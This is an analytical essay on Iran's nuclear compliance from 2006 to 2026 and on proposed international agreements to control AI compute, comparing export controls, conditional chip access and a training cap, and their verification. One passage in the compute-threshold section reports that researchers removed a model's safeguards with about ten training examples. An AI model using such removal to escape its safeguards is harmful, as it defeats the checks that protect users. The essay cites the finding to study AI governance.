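The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By April 2006 it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent in a group of 164 centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had installed roughly 19,000. In 2010 it began enriching to 20 percent, which takes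 about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons.

Iran also built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Iran argued that it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007, so the notice was early. The agency replied that a state could not drop the newer rule on its own. The two sides did disagree about which rule applied, but Iran had created that disagreement, and it concerned a plant that Iran had been hiding.

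For years, then, sanctions and enrichment rose together. Enforcement theorists can reply that the early sanctions were too light. Heavy sanctions came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States cut much of Iran's banking off from the world. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions eased, as president, and an interim nuclear agreement followed that November. This sequence is the best evidence in the Iranian case that economic pressure works. But the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, so Iran accepted better terms than those it had refused when sanctions were lighter.

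### The 2015 deal

Iran signed the full agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile of low-enriched material at 300 kilograms for 15 years. It also cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000 for ten years. Iran again applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors watch its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. In return, the Security Council suspended its sanctions, and the United States and the European Union lifted most of theirs on oil and banking.

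The negotiators also found a way around the veto. Under a mechanism diplomats called snapback, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran, and a single Western government could restore the sanctions.

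The deal included features that fit each theory. Managerial theorists would point to its exact numerical limits, its joint commission for disputes and its handling of small breaches. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and each time it shipped the surplus abroad without penalty. Enforcement theorists would point to snapback, and legitimacy theorists to the expiry dates, since Iran had accepted special limits only for a time and would later be treated like any other member. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but because all the mechanisms operated at once, its compliance doesn't show which of them mattered.

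### The American exit and the rise to 60 percent

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions while Iran was complying. The sanctions clearly came first in this case, whereas between 2006 and 2013 it is hard to say whether pressure drove enrichment or enrichment drove pressure.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, without much success, to preserve some of its trade. In the summer of 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched to 4.5 percent. It announced further steps about every 60 days and said it would reverse them if sanctions relief returned. After the assassination of its leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020, parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January 2021. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that February. In April, days after an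 explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent.

A simple version of the enforcement theory, in which more pressure brings more compliance, fails here. The repeated game explains the episode better if we treat Iran as an enforcer too. After the United States stopped delivering the benefits of the agreement, Iran withdrew its own cooperation in measured, public and reversible steps, much as tit-for-tat prescribes. American sanctions gave Iran little reason to stop, since they had already returned while it was complying.

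This reading does not easily explain Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021, which came after Joe Biden had become president and while diplomats were meeting in Vienna to revive the deal. Iran may have been retaliating for the sabotage or improving its bargaining position, and either would be rational. But a theory that can explain restraint by fear, escalation by retaliation and further escalation by bargaining needs some evidence of Iranian leaders' reasoning, and little is public.

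Snapback did not restrain Iran much either. Britain, France and Germany did not use it until six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. Iran went past the limits one step at a time, and snapback was a poor response to any single step because it would have ended the deal the three countries were trying to save.

### June 2025

The IAEA had meanwhile been asking about uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), by nineteen votes to three with eleven abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States later joined the attacks, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

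All three sites were under safeguards. On the day of the vote, Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing that began that morning prevented the visit, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Nothing suggests that the declaration prompted the attack, and a 12-day air campaign takes far longer than a day to prepare.

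Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, which was due to expire in October. They offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on a way to restart inspections. UN sanctions still returned at the end of September, and Iran then abandoned the Cairo agreement. Russia and China have never accepted that the sanctions are valid.

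### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Associated Press reports that the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit air defences, missile sites and military airfields. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were also attacked. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war and set a 60-day deadline for a final agreement. The deadline passed on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

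Inspections had become part of the bargaining. In June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim arrangement, while Iran said this could happen only after a final deal (the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)). On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against. Snapback had already been used, so they could again veto any new sanctions, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

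Accounts of the referral differ on why Iran was reported. In *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press ties the referral to the old investigation of uranium traces. The Arms Control Association emphasises Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. The difference matters to Iran's defence because the traces were already a problem before the bombing, whereas the lost access is partly a result of it. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution.

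Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out have multiplied. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board that safe access was "materially impossible", a claim of incapacity, which Chayes and Chayes recognise as a defence. The United States and its European allies answered in November that no technical obstacle remained, citing Grossi (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has also said that it cannot discuss monitoring while President Trump threatens its nuclear sites, and on 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded that the agency first condemn the attacks (Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). The agency has taken a managerial approach, proposing "incremental steps" back to inspection (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Small steps would help a government that was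 unable to comply more than one that is holding out for a better settlement or fears that inspectors' findings will be used to choose targets.

### A member that threatens to leave

In early December 2026 Iran was still a party to the treaty. The Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September. By mid-November members were debating withdrawal and a change in nuclear doctrine (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal was a decision for the state as a whole and that parliament would pass urgent legislation once the leadership had decided. The Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya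 Gazeta reported his remarks in *Fars* (2026) and added that the foreign ministry had reaffirmed Iran's commitment to the treaty earlier that month.

Officials closer to the decision have treated withdrawal as a conditional threat. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that withdrawal would depend on American behaviour. In November he suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). The threat is useful to Iran only while it remains a member. Leaving would also require three months' notice, which would warn its enemies.

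Legitimacy theorists have to explain why a government that considers itself betrayed stays in the treaty. Their best answer is that Iran accepts the treaty but rejects how others apply it. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said in October that Iran was a member for now and knew its obligations, but had come under attack despite fully respecting them (Sputnik Iran's *بقائی*, 2026). Eslami's demand for a condemnation fits this view, because Iran wants the agency to apply the rules to those who bombed safeguarded sites as well. Rezaei also said that Iran still holds to a decree by Khamenei forbidding nuclear weapons, though that would be obedience to a religious authority rather than to the treaty.

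The record of 2003 contradicts Baghaei's claim of full compliance. Fear or convenience can explain Iran's membership more simply, and a government that cared nothing for the treaty might well stay in it too. Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving, since inspectors see almost nothing that matters. If it left, it would give up its legal claim to peaceful enrichment, embarrass Russia and China, and give the United States and Israel a reason to strike again.

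### What the enrichment level followed

| Period | Highest enrichment | Inspectors' access | Pressure and relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 to 2005 | Mostly suspended | Additional Protocol applied | Threat of referral; talks with the Europeans |
| 2006 to 2013 | 3.5 percent, then 20 | Declared sites | UN sanctions, then heavy oil and banking sanctions |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67 percent | Additional Protocol and extra monitoring | Sanctions relief, until the United States withdrew it in 2018 |
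| Mid-2019 to June 2025 | 4.5 percent, then 20 and 60 | Extra access ended in 2021 | American sanctions, sabotage, assassination |
| Since June 2025 | Unknown | Undamaged sites, lately only the Bushehr power plant | Bombing, restored UN sanctions, naval blockade |

Enrichment stopped or fell only when Iran both faced a threat and had something to gain by complying. It rose when Iran faced pressure without a credible prospect of relief, both before 2013 and after 2018. This supports the version of enforcement theory in which compliance depends on how much better a state is treated if it complies than if it cheats. The weakness of this version is that the only way to measure how credible an offer looked to Iran is to see whether Iran accepted it.

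The managerial theory is most useful for explaining details, such as the heavy water and the contaminated parts, and the value of exact limits. It cannot explain the original concealment, and the Chayeses' allowance for egregious cases in practice places Iran outside the theory. The legitimacy theory explains what the talks were about better than it explains Iran's conduct. Whether to recognize Iran's enrichment was the issue in 2005 and 2013, and no settlement lasted without that recognition. But Iran was hiding centrifuge work long before it could complain of a referral or a bombing. Secrecy also helped it avoid export controls and its enemies' attention, whatever it thought of the rules.

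### Bombing and the loss of inspections

Murphy reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be working. Bombing can stop a state from enriching uranium in a way that sanctions can't. Defenders of the strikes can also fairly say that inspectors had watched Iran enrich uranium to 60 percent without stopping it.

But the strikes also ended the agency's knowledge of Iran's most important nuclear material, its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Until June 2025 inspectors could verify this stock, which the agency estimates at 440.9 kilograms. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. By November 2026 nobody outside Iran had verified it for 17 months, and Iran had not said what happened to it.

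The repeated game shows why this matters for later enforcement. In the earlier example, even endless punishment failed to deter cheating once discovery took more than 13 periods. Tripling the penalty raises that limit to 27 periods, and multiplying it by ten raises it only to 46. A government that was only just deterred at 13 periods would therefore not be deterred if discovery took four times as long, even if the penalty were ten times as heavy. These numbers are illustrative, and they omit two points in favour of force. Bombing reduces what a cheat can gain, and foreign intelligence agencies keep watching after inspectors have left. Israel and the United States evidently know a lot about Iran's programme, but their findings persuade fewer governments than an inspector's report does, and satellites cannot measure how much uranium is in a tunnel.

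Force can also make inspections riskier for the state being inspected. Inspectors record where nuclear material is, how much there is and which halls are working, and an air force can use the same facts to choose targets. Iran has protested about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme and has asked the IAEA to guarantee confidentiality. Iran has obvious reasons to exaggerate its fear that attackers could get this information, but a government with nothing to hide might share that fear if another country were threatening to bomb its plants.

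The bombing began before the regime's own procedure was finished. The board had found a breach on 12 June, but it did not take the next step, a report to the Security Council, until fifteen months later. The attacks don't seem to have lost the Western governments votes, since 23 members supported the referral and only 19 had supported the original finding, though the board's membership had changed in between. By then the board could report that Iran was keeping inspectors out, but it lacked the evidence to say whether Iran had diverted any uranium. Inspectors can lose access without an attack, as they did when Iran reduced access in 2021 and when North Korea expelled them. But in Iran the attacks ended inspections at the damaged sites within days, when governments most needed to know where the uranium was.

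## What proposed compute agreements would require of states

Inspectors could account for Iran's uranium while they had access to it, because Iran held a scarce material in a few known places. Several proposals for controlling artificial intelligence apply the same idea to computer chips. They differ mainly in whom they would bind. Under some, chip-making countries would withhold chips from rivals. Others would supply chips to any state that accepts inspection, and the strictest would also limit what the United States and China may do.

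### Why chips are easier to control than software

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a chip performs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

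Compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models, according to Ansari's engineering survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and regulators can count computing operations.

There are also very few sellers. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps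 in making an AI chip have only one to three. The controls could also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues measure data centres in H100s, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

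A count of operations is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A fixed limit therefore becomes weaker every year unless governments keep lowering it or also restrict research.

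### Denial: the American chip controls

Under supplier denial, the countries that make a good refuse to sell it, and the buyer promises nothing. The United States has done this with advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. The policy relies on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control other parts of the supply chain.

US rules on chip exports have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip exports worldwide. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only with a new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

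Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Under the new regulation, they also need one if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will rent such companies a significant volume of compute. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Officials decide on applications case by case, and the requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

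The regulation also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

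It is odd to speak of states complying with these controls, because neither China nor Malaysia has promised anything. A chip smuggled into China breaks American law but no Chinese commitment. Malaysia could still suffer for failing to police its companies, and Washington alone would judge whether it had failed. The controls' stated purpose is to keep rivals from using AI for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, and they leave American companies free to train whatever they like at home. They could provide machinery for a safety agreement, but they are not one themselves.

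Export controls also do not stop every shipment. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the controls. In his written testimony, he added that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them, and that no company alone can stop smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

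Nobody has published a reliable count of the missing chips. Chris McGuire, a technology policy specialist, says in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that establishing the number was the hearings' most important task and that Huang did not supply it. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a licence. Investigators are examining whether it was a front for Chinese buyers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

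Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small. That judgement now looks doubtful, though the Megaspeed purchases don't settle the question, because investigators don't know how many of those chips reached China. McGuire expects Congress to tighten the controls before the end of the year. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

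### Conditional access: the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes to turn these controls into a bargain. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would promise to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield models this on an article of the NPT that makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards.

To qualify, a government would have to regulate its own AI developers and track its chips. Developers would notify the government before the largest training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them. Regulators could eventually refuse a run they judged too dangerous, but the agreement would set no international limit on the size of training runs.

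Belfield would build the system in four phases. The first would give each chip a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. The second would record who is responsible for each chip, with random audits. In the third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, such as a way of confirming their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

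How much the agreement would change what a government would have done anyway depends on the state. It would be fairly shallow for a country that already planned to regulate its largest AI developers. It would require more of big importers without such rules, and Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as states that might resent it.

A state that broke the agreement would lose future chip supplies until it complied again. Belfield argues that this would hurt because a stockpile of chips goes out of date within years or even months. But chips already delivered would keep working, so a state close to finishing a dangerous project might accept the loss. The threat is weakest against the countries in the supply chain. The United States could hardly deny itself Nvidia's designs, though Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off their own contributions.

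Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would also reward smuggling and encourage excluded states to build their own chip industries. It might antagonise China, and critics could call it as unfair as the NPT. Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the present controls do not. But he also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Unless the agency were willing to inspect and certify non-members, China would have no way to regain access, and the agreement would amount to supplier denial.

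### A cap on the leading powers

Other designs would also restrict the suppliers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips create an agency to oversee AI training. Limits agreed with the agency would have the force of law in member countries, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improved. Non-member countries would have restricted access to high-end hardware.

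The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They believe that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, and that a halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore aims to restrain every country, including those that never sign.

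The proposed agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of an existing model has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, because dozens of models had passed the main limit by mid-2025 and many are freely available. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only methods on an approved list and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. The agreement's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and companies can keep running existing models.

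The draft treaty would be exceptionally deep. Training GPT-4 took twenty times the computation the draft would permit. Belfield thinks a run of 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, which would be 100,000 times the limit.

To enforce the cap, the draft requires governments to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. A group of that size takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow.

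Governments would have 120 days to register these chips and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously and track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because such advances would make a cap on compute less effective.

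An Executive Council would run the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to agree to any decision, including one to inspect a suspected secret site. A state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The two countries could also amend the agreement for all other parties. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the IAEA's board, but that board can act over objections. In September 2026, it reported Iran to the UN Security Council although Russia and China voted against. Under the draft's rules, either founding member could block a finding against itself or a friendly state.

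The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is meant to create superintelligence, so the purpose of an oversized run would be no defence. An accused state would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member could take them against another member or an outsider if it had credible evidence and the action was necessary and proportionate. They are meant to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The Council would review each action only afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate, but countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise. A state leaving the agreement would have to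 give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still be open to attack if it later pursued superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes also ended inspections at the damaged sites. The draft has a related problem. It would concentrate chips in fewer places, partly so that other states could disable them, and rivals could use the register meant to reassure them to choose targets.

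| | Supplier denial (US controls) | Conditional access (Belfield) | Cap (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Exporters, data centres and chipmakers; target states promise nothing | Supplier states, and importers that want chips | All members, including the United States and China; outsiders face enforcement too |
| Depth | None for the target; lost sales for suppliers | Shallow for states that already regulate AI, deeper for others | Very deep: training stops below the level of 2025 |
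| What an excluded state receives | No advanced chips or large-scale rented compute without a licence | Ordinary chips, but no large quantities of the most advanced | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment, as a rule; possibly rented use of monitored chips |
| What counts as a breach | Unlicensed export or service; for a third country, tolerating evasion | Failing the agency's safeguards, or diverting chips | Unapproved training, undeclared chips, banned research |
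| Who judges | US Commerce Department | The agency checks, and supplier states decide on exports | The American-Chinese Council; a single state may act first |
| Penalty | Export bans on companies; trade and licensing measures against countries | No new chips until the state complies | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage or military strikes |

### What inspectors could establish

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and controlling compute by how close they are to use. Several are available now. Inspectors can visit data centres, cloud companies already keep records of how many chips each customer uses, and electricity consumption reveals large clusters. A chip registry and software to check where chips are located would need engineering work but no scientific advance.

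The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and hardware switches that disable chips without a valid licence all still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take between 18 months and 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues hope that adding security features to existing chips would take only one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Until such tools exist, their draft relies on on-site inspectors.

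Inspectors at a declared site could confirm how many chips it holds and whether they are switched on. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling by power use alone, and Ansari found no published figures on how often inspectors relying on it would be wrong. In one set of tests, software identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their workloads.

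Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 large computing jobs, 10 of them forbidden training runs, software that classified 95 percent of each kind correctly would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors could use these flags to decide where to look, but the flags would be poor grounds for sanctions and far worse grounds for an airstrike.

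Inspecting chips would do little to answer some questions. A government can show what it has declared more easily than it can prove it has hidden nothing, as inspectors learned in Iraq. Inspectors also can't tell from a count of operations whether the finished model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues say monitoring the use of existing models would be harder than monitoring training. They considered this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is less safe for the models of late 2026.

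Older treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases, roughly ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did. These figures show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked best.

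The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both methods, with a technical body alongside separate American and Chinese verification. It also forbids members from obstructing one another's satellites and other intelligence-gathering. Every such clause in the Uppsala data comes from a treaty between two states, so including one in a treaty among more states would be new.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states rarely demand a special inspection of a violator backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual patterns in compute use should trigger an inspection automatically. The draft instead requires American and Chinese consent for each inspection. Automatic triggers would avoid giving either country a veto, but they would need monitoring software accurate enough to avoid frequent inspections of innocent users.

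### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is strongest on supply. Nuclear technology and AI both depend on a physical input that is hard to make, so suppliers can attach conditions to its sale. Both also have peaceful uses that states want, which gives states a reason to accept inspection. Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT, already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for its chip factories.

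In some respects chips are easier to control than nuclear material. The supply chain has fewer companies, and a buyer needs new chips every few years to stay at the frontier. This advantage may not last. China already makes some notable AI chips, and Ansari warns that the dominance of a few manufacturers may end at about the time the best verification tools are ready.

The comparison with uranium fails on quantity because the amount of highly enriched uranium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI ability. Enrichment also gives inspectors a fairly clear warning, since reactors normally don't need uranium enriched to 90 percent, but no number of operations separates safe models from dangerous ones in the same way. Anyone can also copy a model once its developer has released it, which is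 impossible with uranium.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI has a harder dual-use problem than chemical weapons, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast with nuclear technology is smaller, since enrichment plants also have civilian and military uses. Their other two differences apply better to the nuclear comparison. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. An international inspector earns about 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn 500,000 to 3 million, so it would be hard to recruit inspectors who understand the technology.

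The largest difference from the NPT may be how much failure a compute treaty could survive. The NPT has outlasted North Korea's bomb. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence, built by anyone, as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so even one serious breach of their agreement would be intolerable. Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons could do before they negotiated the NPT, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about one to agree to a halt.

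## Which mechanism a compute agreement could rely on

A compute agreement could not rely on a single mechanism, because states would break it for different reasons. An understaffed customs service might miss a crate of smuggled chips. A government might break the rules on purpose if it expects a powerful model to help it win its next war. The United States and China are the most able to train such a model, and both are hard to punish.

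### Errors that help and clarification can fix

Governments that file nuclear reports late would probably file chip reports late too. Companies resell chips, move them between buildings and scrap them, so a register that governments must update every 90 days would contain many innocent errors. Reminders and training suit these lapses better than sanctions do.

Thresholds would cause honest disputes. A developer could train several models just below a limit and merge them, and the parties would have to decide whether that counts as one training run. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and official guidelines treat 10²³ as one sign that a model is general-purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that some of the most dangerous changes to a model need almost no computation. It cites researchers who removed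 safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A technical body could keep revising the thresholds, as managerial theorists would recommend, but no compute threshold would catch changes that small.

The case for help is clearer with weak customs services. Gomes describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. An overworked official could pass such a shipment in good faith. Training would help, and so would a registry where officials could look up each chip's serial number.

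Strong states can also have weak control over local officials. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might protect an AI company that brings jobs and prestige in the same way. An international agency could offer equipment and training as technical help, which would also let its staff see what was happening locally.

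Managerial theorists also rely on openness, which is harder to get when the information is valuable. Anthropic, an American AI company, let outside evaluators examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of agreements on advanced AI, expects a similar conflict between transparency and security when states monitor one another. Inspectors could publish a verdict and keep the evidence secret, but rival governments would then have to trust the inspectors.

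None of this helps with a government that wants a forbidden model. It understands the threshold and has the skill to stay below it, and technical assistance might only teach it how inspectors work.

### A cheat that becomes too strong to punish

In the earlier repeated game, the threat of endless punishment stopped deterring cheating once discovery took more than 13 periods. That result assumed that other states would always punish any cheating they discovered. A forbidden AI model might prevent this, for example by giving its owner such an advantage in cyberwar that no other state dares to impose sanctions.

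Suppose that there is a probability q that the cheat has become too strong to punish by the time of discovery. The expected punishment shrinks by that fraction, and the threat of endless punishment deters only if

g(1 − δ^L) ≤ (1 − q)·p·δ^L.

As before, g is the gain and p the penalty per period, δ is the discount factor, and L is the delay before discovery. If g = p, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1/(2 − q). With δ = 0.95, the longest delay at which the penalty still deters falls from 13 periods when q = 0 to 7 when q = 0.5.

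This version favours the enforcers because it assumes the gain ends at discovery. A state that escaped punishment would probably keep using its model. Including that continued gain changes the condition to δ^L ≥ 1/(2 − 2q), which is much harder to meet.

| Chance of escape (q) | Longest delay that deters if the gain ends at discovery | Longest delay that deters if an escaped cheat keeps gaining |
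|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | No delay is short enough |

Heavier penalties can make up for some of this. In the version where the gain ends at discovery, restoring the 13-period limit takes twice the penalty if q is 0.5 and ten times the penalty if q is 0.9. No penalty is heavy enough to restore it if escape is certain.

The chance of escape should also grow with time. If a cheat has a 10 percent chance of escaping in each period, the limit is again 7 periods, because by then its chance of having escaped is 52 percent. Fast inspection therefore matters more than in the nuclear version of the model, because it both shortens the time a cheat can gain and catches the cheat while others can still respond.

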